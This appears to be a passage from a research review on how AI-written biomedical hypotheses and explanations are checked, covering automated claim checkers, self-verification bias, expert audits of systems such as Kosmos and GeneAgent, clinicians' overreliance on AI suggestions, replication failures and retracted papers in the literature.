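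In a separate breakdown by type of claim, the graph's changes to verdicts were right 72% of the time for drug side effects, 68% for drugs and the diseases they treat, and only 51% for links between genes and diseases. Target hypotheses usually start from a link between a gene and a disease, so the 51% figure is relevant here, though it comes from just 31 claims.

### Claims that the hallucination rate leaves out

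MedRAGChecker's hallucination rate counts only claims that the passages contradict. It leaves out claims that the passages neither support nor contradict, even though those claims have no source.

With BioPortal and the gating rule, the checker labeled 54.6% of Meditron3-8B's claims as supported, 13.5% as contradicted, and 31.9% as neither. The hallucination rate counts only the contradicted claims, about one in seven, although nearly half of all claims lacked support.

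The omission matters even more for a hypothesis than for a medical answer. Nobody seems to have studied whether icariin reduces apathy in vascular dementia, so there is probably no paper denying that it does. An explanation could present this effect as a finding and still have a hallucination rate of zero. The share of claims without support is a better measure, if the checker counts labeled inferences separately.

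### GeneAgent: checking against curated databases

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *GeneAgent*, built a system that checks claims mainly against databases that experts maintain. A user enters a list of genes, such as those that are unusually active in a tumor. GPT-4 names a biological process that the genes share and describes what they do. The system then checks its own answer:

1. It turns the answer into claims, for example that six genes, including ERBB2 and KRAS, take part in a particular kind of growth signaling.
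2. It uses the gene names to query 18 databases through four online tools.
3. It writes a report that gives a verdict on each claim, with the evidence.
4. It revises the name of the process and the description, checks them again, and writes a final version.

To keep the test fair, Wang and colleagues blocked databases that contained the correct names for the gene lists being tested. They used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, so a current model might well do better at both writing and checking.

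GeneAgent produced 15,903 claims for 1,106 gene lists. It could check all but 0.4%, which contained no gene names to look up. Two experts then reviewed its decisions on 132 claims from ten randomly chosen lists, according to NIH (2025), the US agency whose researchers developed the system.

| GeneAgent's verdict | All checked claims | Claims that the experts reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 84% | 88 (67%) |
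| Partly supported | 1% | 15 (11%) |
| Refuted | 8% | 28 (21%) |
| No clear decision | 7% | 1 (1%) |

The experts considered 122 of the 132 decisions correct, or 92%. Given the sample size, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 87% to 96%, and the range should be somewhat wider because the claims came from only ten lists. All ten came from one collection on proteins in cancer, and GeneAgent refuted a far larger share of their claims than it did overall. The 92% may therefore not apply to the other lists.

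The experts judged a decision correct if it matched the evidence in GeneAgent's own report. They did not have to search for other evidence or decide whether the claim was true. The 92% therefore measures how well GeneAgent interprets the evidence it finds, not how well it searches.

That distinction matters because both error types that Wang and colleagues describe are search failures. In one, GeneAgent rejected an accurate process name because the databases contained too little about it. In the other, it accepted a wrong name because it had queried a database unsuited to the claim. Either decision could match the evidence in the report, so the experts could have marked it correct.

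GeneAgent also has no verdict for claims that the databases don't address. It has to refute them or leave them undecided, so some "refuted" claims may only be unsupported. An automatic revision could then delete a claim that is true but new.

The revisions improved the final answers slightly. GeneAgent revised its output for 703 of the 794 lists with at least one claim it had not fully supported. On the largest set of lists, the average similarity between its name for the process and the correct one was 0.705 (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.689 for GPT-4 without checking. The similarity was above 0.9 for 170 of the 1,106 lists, compared with 104 for GPT-4 alone.

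### Whether the checker should be a different model

A model that has learned something false may write it and then accept it when asked to check. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied this with six models that answered questions about medical images. When the models checked their own answers in a new session, they accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones on average. Every model was also more likely to accept its own mistakes than those of the other models, with odds between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high.

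Even when Jin and colleagues hid the wrong answer and had the model answer the question again, it gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79.0% of the time. They also had the model check and revise its answers in a loop. After five rounds, at most 5.9% of the initially wrong answers were right, and the checker still accepted most of the others. These were fairly small models working with images, so the rates may be quite different for text. But any loop that rewrites an explanation until its own checker accepts it could fail in the same way.

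Asking a narrower question helped. Jin and colleagues had the model identify one visible detail that would distinguish its answer from an alternative, then look for that detail without seeing either answer. For a drug mechanism, the equivalent question might be "In which species did this study measure apathy?" instead of "Is this claim correct?"

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared 37 models on nine sets of problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge. They measured how much a checker helps as

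verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct.

If a model answers 70% of questions correctly, and 80% of the answers a checker accepts are correct, the gain from checking is 10 percentage points. The gain was largest when the checker came from a different model family and smallest when a model checked itself. It was also consistently higher for mathematical and logical problems, so a checker may help less with facts about biology.

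The evidence from newer models is less clear. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing about software. Two reviews by the model that had written the material, each in a new session, found 42.7% of the errors. One such review plus one by a different model found 56.7%. But this was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest of the outside models, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been a better reviewer. A small outside model did no better than the original model.

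A model isn't always worst at catching its own mistakes. In a test on difficult mathematics, *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at catching errors in its own solutions, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions. Gemini's errors may just have been harder to spot.

### Whether the evidence is independent

Giving the checker a different source of evidence may matter more than using a different model. GeneAgent uses GPT-4 as both writer and checker, but the checker has database records that the writer did not have. According to *VeriHarness* (2026), this kind of arrangement can work because the checker can look up evidence for one specific claim and can focus entirely on testing it instead of producing an answer.

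*EdgeJury* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach. Several small models answer the same question, and a claim counts as "consistent" if at least three of the answers support it and none contradicts it. The system consults no outside source at this stage. If the models all learned the same misconception, a claim that repeats it will pass. This is a real possibility. In research that Song cites, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Agreement among models can help find doubtful claims, but it can't show that any paper supports the claims that pass.

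MedRAGChecker's text score is not fully independent of the three models that wrote the answers, because Ji and colleagues trained their three checkers from those same models. Training on GPT-4.1's verdicts may have removed some of the shared blind spots, but nobody measured how many.

A knowledge graph is also not always a second source. If software such as SemRep extracted a link from the same abstract that the text checker reads, agreement between the graph and the text provides no additional evidence, and a reader who sees both may count one paper twice. Provenance records make this easy to check, because the link and the citation would have the same PMID.

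A test can have the same weakness. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the processes associated with 56 gene lists, and compared its answers with those of a standard tool, g:Profiler. When GPT-4 was given GeneAgent's reports, 80.7% of its answers matched, compared with 56.0% when it had no background information. But GeneAgent also queries g:Profiler, among other tools, when it writes those reports. Wang and colleagues describe blocking g:Profiler only for a different group of gene lists, so the reports may have contained some of the answers.

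### Planted errors and real ones

Ye, He and colleagues (2026), in *CuraView*, check a different kind of text, the summary that a hospital writes when a patient goes home. Their system turns the patient's record into a knowledge graph and gives each sentence in the summary one of four grades:

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | The record supports the sentence explicitly | The summary and the record list the same diagnosis |
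| E2 | The record supports it indirectly | The summary mentions diabetes, and the patient has long taken metformin |
| E3 | The record does not support it | The summary mentions an operation that is not in the record |
| E4 | The record contradicts it | The summary gives an aspirin dose of 325 mg, and the record gives 81 mg |

These grades would suit drug hypotheses better than MedRAGChecker's hallucination rate, because they separate unsupported claims from contradicted ones and still count both as problems.

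To test the system, Ye and colleagues had one program plant errors in real summaries and another look for them. In summaries for 50 patients, the best version found 90.9% of the contradictions, and 76.5% of those it reported were real. The same model without special training found 43.0% of the contradictions.

The 76.5% depends heavily on how common errors are in the text. By default, the program planted errors in 40% of suitable sentences. If 40% of all the test sentences contained a contradiction, the reported results would mean that the checker wrongly flagged about 19% of the sentences without one. With the same error rates, only about one in five warnings would be correct in a text where 5% of sentences contained a contradiction. A team that tests a checker on planted errors could therefore get more false alarms than it expects in ordinary use.

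Real errors may also differ in kind from planted ones. Ye and colleagues ran CuraView on 25 summaries written by another medical model, Meditron-7B. CuraView flagged 45 of the 154 sentences and classed 38 of those as invented facts. Invented facts made up less than 5% of the planted errors in its training data, and it recognized them poorly in the main test, with an F1 score of 0.111. No doctor checked the 45 flagged sentences, so some of the warnings may be false. CuraView may also have missed other invented facts.

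An invented fact is hard to catch because no record contradicts it. A wrong dose conflicts with the prescription record, but if the records don't mention an operation, the checker has to decide whether it never happened or nobody wrote it down. CuraView flagged a true statement that a patient had received fluids through a drip, because the treatment was implied in the discharge instructions but missing from the list of procedures. Published research has far larger gaps than a hospital record, so a missing source is even weaker evidence that a claim about a drug is false.

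Causal claims, which make up most of the links in a mechanistic explanation, are even harder to check. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that CuraView can't reliably check a statement such as "better kidney function led to the patient stopping a drug". The record might show that the patient's kidney function improved and that the patient stopped the drug soon afterwards, but not that one led to the other.

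## What does expert review find, and what does it miss?

Expert reviewers can catch errors that automatic checkers miss, particularly in the inferences that join facts into a mechanism. But two experts often disagree about the same claim, and even experienced doctors accept many wrong suggestions when they believe an AI made them. A reviewer who knows the field well may also fill a gap in an argument from memory and approve an explanation that contains no evidence for that step.

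### The Kosmos audit

A November 2025 audit reported in *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) is especially useful because it scored facts and inferences separately. The researchers arranged the audit for their own system, also called Kosmos, which Edison Scientific develops. After a scientist provides a dataset and a research objective, Kosmos spends up to 12 hours analyzing the data, searching the literature and proposing hypotheses. An average run covers about 1,500 papers and produces 42,000 lines of code. Every statement in the final reports cites either a paper or the code behind an analysis.

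Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports and asked expert scientists to judge them. The reviewers could read the report but not the papers or code that it cited. Their task depended on the type of statement:

- For a *data analysis* statement, they redid the analysis from the same dataset.
- For a *literature* statement, they searched for papers themselves.
- For a *synthesis* statement, which interprets the results, they decided whether it was a reasonable inference from the report. They had to assume that the facts behind it were correct.

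| Type of statement | Accepted | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74% to 92% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64% to 92% |
| Synthesis | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36% to 77% |

The paper gives only percentages, but these counts fit them and add up to 102. Nineteen synthesis statements are too few to show whether most of Kosmos's syntheses would pass. The audit is better evidence that syntheses do worse than the other statements, of which the reviewers accepted 70 out of 83. If all types were equally reliable, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. But that calculation treats the statements as independent, and statements from the same report share data and a line of argument.

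The instructions for literature statements defined "refuted" as not supported by the literature, so the rejected statements include both unsupported and contradicted claims. One rejected statement attributed a specialized role in cell membranes to carnosine, a small molecule found in the brain. The reviewer objected that carnosine dissolves in water and that part of the claimed role had little evidence. Most of that objection is about missing support rather than contrary evidence.

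The audit also doesn't show how often Kosmos's citations support its claims. A statement with an irrelevant citation would pass if the reviewer found a different paper that supported it.

### Why synthesis did worst

The low score for synthesis is striking because the reviewers took the underlying facts for granted. Suppose a synthesis rests on two facts, each correct 84% of the time, and the inference from them is reasonable 58% of the time. If these are independent, the chance of a reasonable inference from two correct facts is

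0.84 × 0.84 × 0.58 ≈ 0.41.

An example from the audit shows how an inference can fail even when the measurement behind it is sound. One Kosmos report was about mice that entered a cold, torpor-like state, which protects the brain from injury, after researchers activated certain neurons. The polyunsaturated share of one class of membrane fats was 31.0% in these mice and 30.0% in mice that had the same neurons activated but stayed warm. Kosmos took this difference as evidence that the brain remodels its membranes to adapt to cold, which could help them keep working.

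The reviewer rejected the inference. The value for untreated mice was 30.6%, between those of the two groups, and the report gave no evidence that such a small change would preserve a membrane's function. Other changes in the membrane could also have offset this one.

Another reviewer accepted a synthesis from the same experiment. Two metabolites rose and fell together only in the cold mice, and Kosmos attributed this to temperature rather than to the activated neurons. The experiment had controlled for that obvious alternative, because both groups had the same neurons activated and only one was cold.

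Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos does poorly on synthesis because it tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. Reviewers also found that it made claims that were too strong. A dataset may also be unable to distinguish one mechanism from another. For example, Kosmos concluded that the cold brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA, not making new ones. But the data recorded the amount of each substance, not how fast the brain was producing it. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that Kosmos therefore could not rule out new production.

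### AI agents against Cochrane reviews

Another way to use expert judgment is to compare an AI's conclusions with ones that experts have already written. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) does this with reviews from the Cochrane database, which doctors and health agencies widely treat as the standard for summarizing medical evidence. Its benchmark, SciConBench, turns each review's objective into a question and uses the review's conclusions as the correct answer. The AI agent can search the web, but software blocks the review itself and other pages that would reveal the answer.

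A language model splits the agent's conclusion and the experts' conclusion into atomic facts. Another model then compares them to calculate two scores:

precision = share of the agent's facts that the Cochrane review supports × (1 − share that it contradicts)

recall = share of the experts' facts that the agent's conclusion covers.

F1 again combines the two. The table shows four of the seven models in the September 2026 results, which cover 185 recent Cochrane reviews.

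| Model | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

OpenAI's o3-deep-research had the best F1, 0.34, when the benchmark first appeared. GPT-6.1 Sol did clearly better, although on a different set of Cochrane reviews, and models released since September may do even better.

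The scoring method doesn't explain the low scores. When Jung and colleagues submitted the experts' conclusions as if an agent had written them, they got an F1 of 0.95. An independent expert would probably score lower, because two careful people can summarize the same evidence differently. Nobody has measured how much lower, and writing a Cochrane review can take more than two years.

Most of the facts that lowered precision were unsupported rather than contradicted. For o3-deep-research, the Cochrane reviews supported 45.0% of the facts, contradicted 6.3%, and neither supported nor contradicted the other 48.7%. That last group must include some true statements that the reviews don't mention.

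Although only 6.3% of the facts were contradicted, 73.1% of the conclusions contained at least one contradicted fact, because each conclusion contained about 30 facts. If the errors were independent, that figure would have been 86%, so the errors clustered somewhat.

OpenEvidence, an AI search tool that many US doctors use, had access to the Cochrane reviews during the test. Even so, 50.8% of its conclusions contained at least one fact that contradicted the relevant review.

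Jung's group also read 20 logs of agents at work. Eighteen showed failures of synthesis, such as presenting "very uncertain" evidence as firmer than it was or inventing the size of an effect. Only 6 showed problems with finding or choosing sources. This fits the Kosmos audit. But most of the questions were about whether treatments work, not how, so a drug researcher can't use the scores to estimate what share of an AI-written mechanism is likely to be wrong.

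### When two doctors read the same text

Jung's group tested the automatic scoring by having two doctors label the same facts by hand. For the precision score, each doctor decided whether a Cochrane review supported a fact, contradicted it or did neither. They chose the same label only 69.1% of the time.

Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

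kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The doctors' kappa was 0.519, which implies that they would have agreed on about 36% of the facts by chance. They agreed more on recall, at 83.2% with a kappa of 0.658, but that task had only two labels.

These doctors worked from written guidelines and had done several practice rounds together. They also had the sources in front of them, so their disagreements came from how they read the text rather than from what each had found. For example, one doctor might accept a fact that leaves out the comparison group, while the other requires the group to be included.

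The Kosmos audit's published methods mention no second reviewer for each statement. If scientists disagreed about syntheses as often as the doctors did about precision, a second reviewer would have given a different verdict on about 6 of the 19. The confidence interval of 36% to 77% accounts only for the small sample, so the full uncertainty is larger.

The doctors took about six minutes per fact. At that rate, one reviewer would need a little over an hour for the eleven claims in the icariin explanation. A Kosmos run typically produces 75 to 100 claims, which would take 7.5 to 10 hours. Searching for evidence would take longer than reading a supplied text.

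### How citations affect trust

Citations are meant to make answers easier to check, but they may also make checking seem less necessary. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) recruited 303 people online and invited each to ask a chatbot ten questions. The answers had zero, one or five citations, depending on the group. Some participants saw links to relevant web pages, while others saw links chosen at random from earlier participants' questions. Everyone rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

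Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one citation and five was too small to be reliable.

According to the abstract, trust increased even when the citations were random, but the regression supports this only weakly. Citations added 0.394 points to trust, and making them random subtracted 0.268. Trust was therefore only about 0.13 points higher with random citations than with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The safer conclusion is that relevant citations raised trust and random ones may have raised it slightly.

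Participants didn't check most of the citations. They could see a link's address by hovering over it, and 83 of the 197 people who were shown citations did so at least once, but only for 9.8% of the answers that had a citation. Hovering is also a much weaker check than reading the page. When participants checked a citation that had been picked at random, they trusted the answer no more than people trusted answers without citations. But finding a random citation didn't noticeably reduce their trust in the chatbot's later answers.

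The participants were members of the public asking questions of their choice in a paid online task. A scientist deciding whether to fund an experiment has much more reason to open a paper, so the 9.8% figure probably doesn't apply to them. The effect on trust might still apply, because a busy reviewer can also take a row of citations as a sign that someone has already done the checking.

### Wrong suggestions and experienced readers

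Overreliance means accepting an AI output that a person would have rejected after checking it. The best evidence on experts comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed a new AI product had produced the ratings, but the researchers had simulated the product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

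| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The experiment had no baseline, so the drop in accuracy from right to wrong suggestions combines the benefit of a right suggestion with the harm from a wrong one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes another experiment, in which wrong AI advice pushed the accuracy of 223 health professionals significantly below a baseline.

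Doctors make the same mistake with real patients. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of cases in which software wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from heart tracings. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of the cases, and 10% of all the cases led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

These results may not apply directly to drug hypotheses. A trained reader can often see the correct rating for a mammogram, whereas a scientist reading a new hypothesis knows that nobody has the answer yet and may be more skeptical from the start. But *Cognitive reshaping* also reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. The icariin explanation draws on research on neurons, primates and dementia patients, and few reviewers know all three fields well.

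### Whether explanations help

The evidence is mixed on whether explanations protect readers from wrong answers by exposing the reasoning. According to *Cognitive reshaping*, explanations don't consistently reduce overreliance, and they sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports a similar result. A model's list of possible diagnoses helped less experienced doctors but not specialists. The benefit was much smaller when the model's output was biased, and adding step-by-step reasoning or further analysis did not restore it.

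There is still little research on this question. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* notes that most earlier studies measured whether a model's diagnosis was correct but not how its explanation influenced the doctor. This gap matters more for drug hypotheses, because the explanation is most of what the reviewer receives. A reviewer who reads only an explanation of icariin has nothing to compare it with, whereas a doctor can compare a diagnosis with a scan or a blood test.

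### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

One possible safeguard is to have reviewers write down their own judgment before they see the AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this order in *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), a randomized trial in which 70 US doctors worked through difficult diagnostic cases with a customized GPT-4. One group could use the AI from the start. The other answered each case with ordinary resources such as PubMed, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers.

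The doctors who judged first scored 75% before they saw the AI's analysis and 82% afterward. Those who used the AI from the start scored 85%. The three-percentage-point difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from about 2 points in favor of judging first to 8 points in favor of starting with the AI). On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who started with the AI did significantly better, by 8.9%.

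Judging first may still be useful for reviewing hypotheses. In Everett and colleagues' study, the AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so a doctor who deferred to it would usually have gained. An independent first judgment is most valuable when the AI is wrong, but the study didn't deliberately include wrong advice to test who would resist it. Dratsch's experiment included wrong advice but didn't compare the two orders. A useful trial would give scientists explanations with known faults and have half of the scientists assess the evidence before reading the explanations.

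Transcripts from Everett's group also suggested that the doctor's answer influenced the AI, even though the group had instructed it to analyze each case independently before considering that answer. A team that wants a second opinion from a model should therefore leave its own verdict out of the prompt.

### The reference that Topaz missed

Maxim Topaz, who led the *Lancet* audit of fabricated references, began that work after nearly publishing one. Topaz had studied AI for 15 years when an AI tool used to polish a paper inserted a citation to a study that didn't exist. In CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, Topaz recalls that the citation passed several layers of peer review before an editor caught it.

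Topaz knew that such tools invent references and had checked all the citations, according to a Chinese-language interview with 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*. The fake reference was still in the text after that check and several rounds of revision. The interview doesn't make clear whether Topaz looked at the fake and believed it, or whether the tool added it after the check, in which case even a perfect check would have missed it.

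This is a single anecdote, but it fits the finding that journals rarely catch fabricated references. In ThePrint's *1 in every 277 biomedical papers worldwide has a fake citation* (2026), Topaz said that reviewers can't reasonably be expected to verify every reference and that publishers should run automatic checks before peer review. That seems sensible, because software can look up a title in seconds, which leaves reviewers more time to check whether the cited paper supports the claim.

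### How the design of a review changes what it finds

The expert reviews of Kosmos, GeneAgent and HGCR asked different questions, so each could catch errors that the others would miss.

| Design | Example | Good at finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers work out the answer without the cited sources | Kosmos (data and literature statements) | Mistakes in the original analysis; evidence that the system overlooked | Citations that don't support their claims |
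| Reviewers see the evidence that the system used | GeneAgent | Misread sources | Contrary evidence that the system didn't retrieve |
| Reviewers rate how plausible the explanation is | HGCR | Conflicts with established biology | Plausible steps with no source |

*I wrote this without the sources.* One Kosmos statement reported a very strong negative correlation between a type of fat and carnosine in the warm mice. The reviewer who redid the analysis found only a weak correlation that was not statistically significant. Kosmos had apparently mixed up the values for some of the mice. A reviewer who only read the report would have had no reason to suspect the error. Expert review is also slow, and a reviewer who fails to find the right paper can reject a true claim.

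Showing reviewers the system's sources is the only one of the three designs that tests the citation itself. It is also faster, since reviewers don't have to search, but it limits them to the sources the system provides. The experts who approved 92% of GeneAgent's decisions were judging its interpretation of its own evidence. The gap between that figure and the 82.1% for Kosmos's literature statements doesn't show that GeneAgent is more accurate or that its reviewers were more lenient, because the systems, claims and questions all differed. To compare the designs fairly, researchers would have to give the same claims to two groups of reviewers and show the sources to only one.

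The experts who read HGCR's explanations found all five plausible, including the one for icariin, even though the reviewer had to supply the premise about dopamine. A source check would have found a gap at that step, the most important in the explanation. Expertise makes such gaps easier to overlook because someone who knows the field can fill them without effort.

Similarly, experts can rate a false mechanism highly. Academic groups that worked with Kosmos's developers rated its valuable findings as moderately to completely novel, and estimated that an average run did work that would have taken them about six months. The questionnaire they answered asked about value, novelty and depth of reasoning, but not whether the findings were correct.

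Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of unsupported claims and wrongly flag 10% of supported ones. If their errors are independent and a team flags every claim that either reviewer doubts, the pair would miss 9% of the unsupported claims (0.3 × 0.3) and wrongly flag 19% of the supported ones (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). But two specialists in the same field have probably learned the same accepted mechanisms, so they would miss some of the same errors. A second reviewer from a neighboring field might catch more of the errors that the first one misses.

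A detailed scoring guide may also reduce disagreement. The doctors who graded the answers in Everett's trial used a 19-point scale, and their scores had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They reconciled any scores that differed by more than two points, which may have raised that figure.

Jung's group had a third doctor settle disagreements. If two reviewers each read 100 claims and agree on 69 of them, the third reads only the other 31. At six minutes per claim, this takes about 23 hours of expert time, compared with 10 for a single reviewer. A team could save time by having one person check the routine facts and using all the reviewers only for the inferences, where Kosmos did worst.

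## What if the literature is wrong or silent?

Most of the checks described so far compare an explanation with published papers or with databases built from them. If the papers are wrong, or if none covers a step in the explanation, researchers need other evidence, such as human genetics, a comparison with chance or a new experiment.

### Findings that don't replicate

In research on amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, many claims supported by published papers were probably false. Earlier studies had reported that more than 100 potential drugs slowed the disease in mice. The ALS Therapy Development Institute tested them in the same mouse model and found that none worked (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021, *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*). Eight of the drugs also failed in clinical trials involving thousands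 of people. An AI explanation that cited one of the earlier papers for "this drug slows ALS in mice" would have passed any check of whether the paper supported the claim.

Two drug companies reported similar trouble reproducing research on cancer and related fields. Prinz and colleagues wrote in 2011 that Bayer had reproduced about 25% of the promising findings it tested, and Begley and Ellis wrote in 2012 that Amgen had reproduced 11%. But Kane and Kimmelman point out in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?* (2021) that neither report defined reproducibility, identified the experiments or explained how the companies had repeated them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the original findings were wrong or the companies ran the experiments differently.

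The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology was much more open. Errington's team planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 high-impact papers published between 2010 and 2012. Reviewers had to approve each protocol before lab work began, so the team couldn't change its methods after seeing the results. It completed only 50 experiments, from 23 papers. One obstacle was that the data needed to calculate the original effect size were public for just 4 of the 193 experiments (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021, *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*). About a third of the original authors gave no help or didn't reply.

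The table covers effects that the original papers reported as positive and gave as numbers.

| Outcome of the replication | Effects |
|---|---|
| Same direction as the original | 80 of 101 (79%) |
| Same direction and statistically significant | 42 of 97 (43%) |
| Successful on at least three of five measures | 39 of 97 (40%) |
| At least as large as the original | 3 of 97 (3%) |

Chance alone would put about half of the effects in the same direction, so the 79% is less reassuring than it looks. Given the size of the experiments, about 87% of the replications should have been significant if they were consistent with the originals. The median effect in the replications was also 85% smaller than in the original papers. For a drug hypothesis, the size of the effect may matter more than whether it exists, since a drug with a small fraction of its reported effect may be too weak to help anyone.

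A failed replication doesn't prove the original finding was wrong. The finding may hold only under narrower conditions than first thought, or the second laboratory may have made a mistake. These were also prominent cancer papers from more than a decade ago, so the 40% is not a success rate for biology in general.

Kane and Kimmelman used the project to estimate how often a high-impact positive paper would hold up. Of 17 completed replication studies, 5 reproduced important parts of the original and 6 gave mixed results. Counting half of the mixed ones as successes gave 8 of 17, or 47%. Counting every study that the project had planned but not completed as a failure gave 8 of 50, or 16%, which is a lower bound. If two links in an explanation each rest on one such paper, and the errors are independent, the chance that both hold up is

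0.47 × 0.47 ≈ 0.22.

Many links have much better evidence than that. The evidence that imatinib inhibits BCR-ABL, for example, doesn't depend on any single paper. Recent and surprising links are the ones to worry about, and a new hypothesis often needs at least one of them.

A finding can also mislead even when it replicates. Errington's team notes that every laboratory that repeats an experiment may repeat the same design flaw. A result that is sound in mice also may not apply to people. Kane and Kimmelman cite an estimate that as many as 19 in 20 cancer drugs that enter clinical development never reach the market.

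### Results that nobody publishes

Searching for contrary evidence works only if somebody has published it. Kane and Kimmelman cite an estimate that 58% of animal studies are eventually published, and note that negative findings often go unreported.

Suppose 40 laboratories test a drug that does nothing. By the usual statistical standard, about one of them will find a significant benefit by chance. If only that laboratory publishes, a retrieval system will find one paper in favor of the drug and none against it. The literature will then support the claim that the drug works, and a more thorough search won't change that.

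Journals also tend to prefer papers in which every experiment supports the same conclusion. By Kane and Kimmelman's count, 13 of the 17 completed replication studies included at least one experimental claim that failed to reproduce. If the original laboratories had obtained those results, their papers would have been less coherent and probably harder to publish. A language model prompted for a coherent narrative is therefore drawing on papers that journals selected partly for coherence.

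### Retracted papers

When a journal retracts (formally withdraws) a paper, copies stay in circulation. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) searched for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a collection of academic papers used to train language models, and found about one in three of them.

Researchers keep citing retracted papers too. In a random sample of 400 papers that journals had retracted at least two years earlier, 53% had been cited a year or more after the retraction. None of the 24 late citations that the study examined closely mentioned the retraction, and 15 relied on the retracted results. A sample of 24 is too small to give a reliable rate, but it means an explanation can depend on a retracted paper indirectly, by citing a later paper that used its results.

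Models usually fail to recognize retracted papers from memory. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had attracted a lot of attention. Without web access, the models recognized 12% to 18% of the retractions, and even when they were right, their reasons were usually wrong. Asking all three models would have helped only a little, because they all missed the same 125 papers.

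Tools that can search do better but still miss many retractions. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (2026), Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. For each paper, they asked every tool for an overview of the topic and a list of relevant articles, then asked about the paper itself.

| Tool | Topics where the retracted paper appeared without a warning | Papers with all five answers correct |
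|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | 2 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| ChatGPT 5 | 3 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Claude | 6 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| Consensus | 6 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| ScienceOS | 6 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| SciSpace | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The last three are the ones marketed for research. Labenbacher's group suspects that they rely on databases that are slow to record retractions. The test was strict. It counted a vague warning such as "controversial" as a failure, and ten of the papers were the most cited retracted papers on record, which a search is especially likely to find. Newer versions may do better.

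A low count of retracted papers in a chatbot's answers isn't always a good sign. *AI misuse of retracted literature* reports a test in which three chatbots each answered 93 questions, each about a different retracted stem cell paper. ChatGPT based 74 of its answers on retracted papers, Grok 3 based 53, and DeepSeek based one. But ChatGPT was also the best at identifying the paper behind each question, so DeepSeek may have avoided the retracted papers mainly by failing to find them.

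Looking up each reference in a database is a far more reliable way to find retractions than asking a model. OpenAlex, a free index of research, contained 397 retracted papers from the random sample and had flagged 392 of them as retracted. The lookup would not catch an unretracted paper that relies on retracted results.

People can also publish false papers so that AI systems will retrieve them, and any claim taken from such a paper would count as supported.

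### True ideas that no paper states

Google's Co-Scientist is a group of AI agents that search the literature, propose hypotheses, criticize them and rank them in a tournament. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which it proposed a mechanism that researchers had already discovered in the laboratory but hadn't yet published. The researchers asked it how one kind of mobile DNA, which can carry genes for antibiotic resistance, had spread across so many species of bacteria. Its top-ranked answer was that the DNA interacts with the tails of various phages (viruses that infect bacteria) and so reaches a wider range of hosts.

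A program that deleted every unsupported claim would have deleted that answer. The case makes the system look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers knew their question had an answer and knew how to ask it. Most unsupported ideas a system produces will be wrong, and a laboratory can't test them all.

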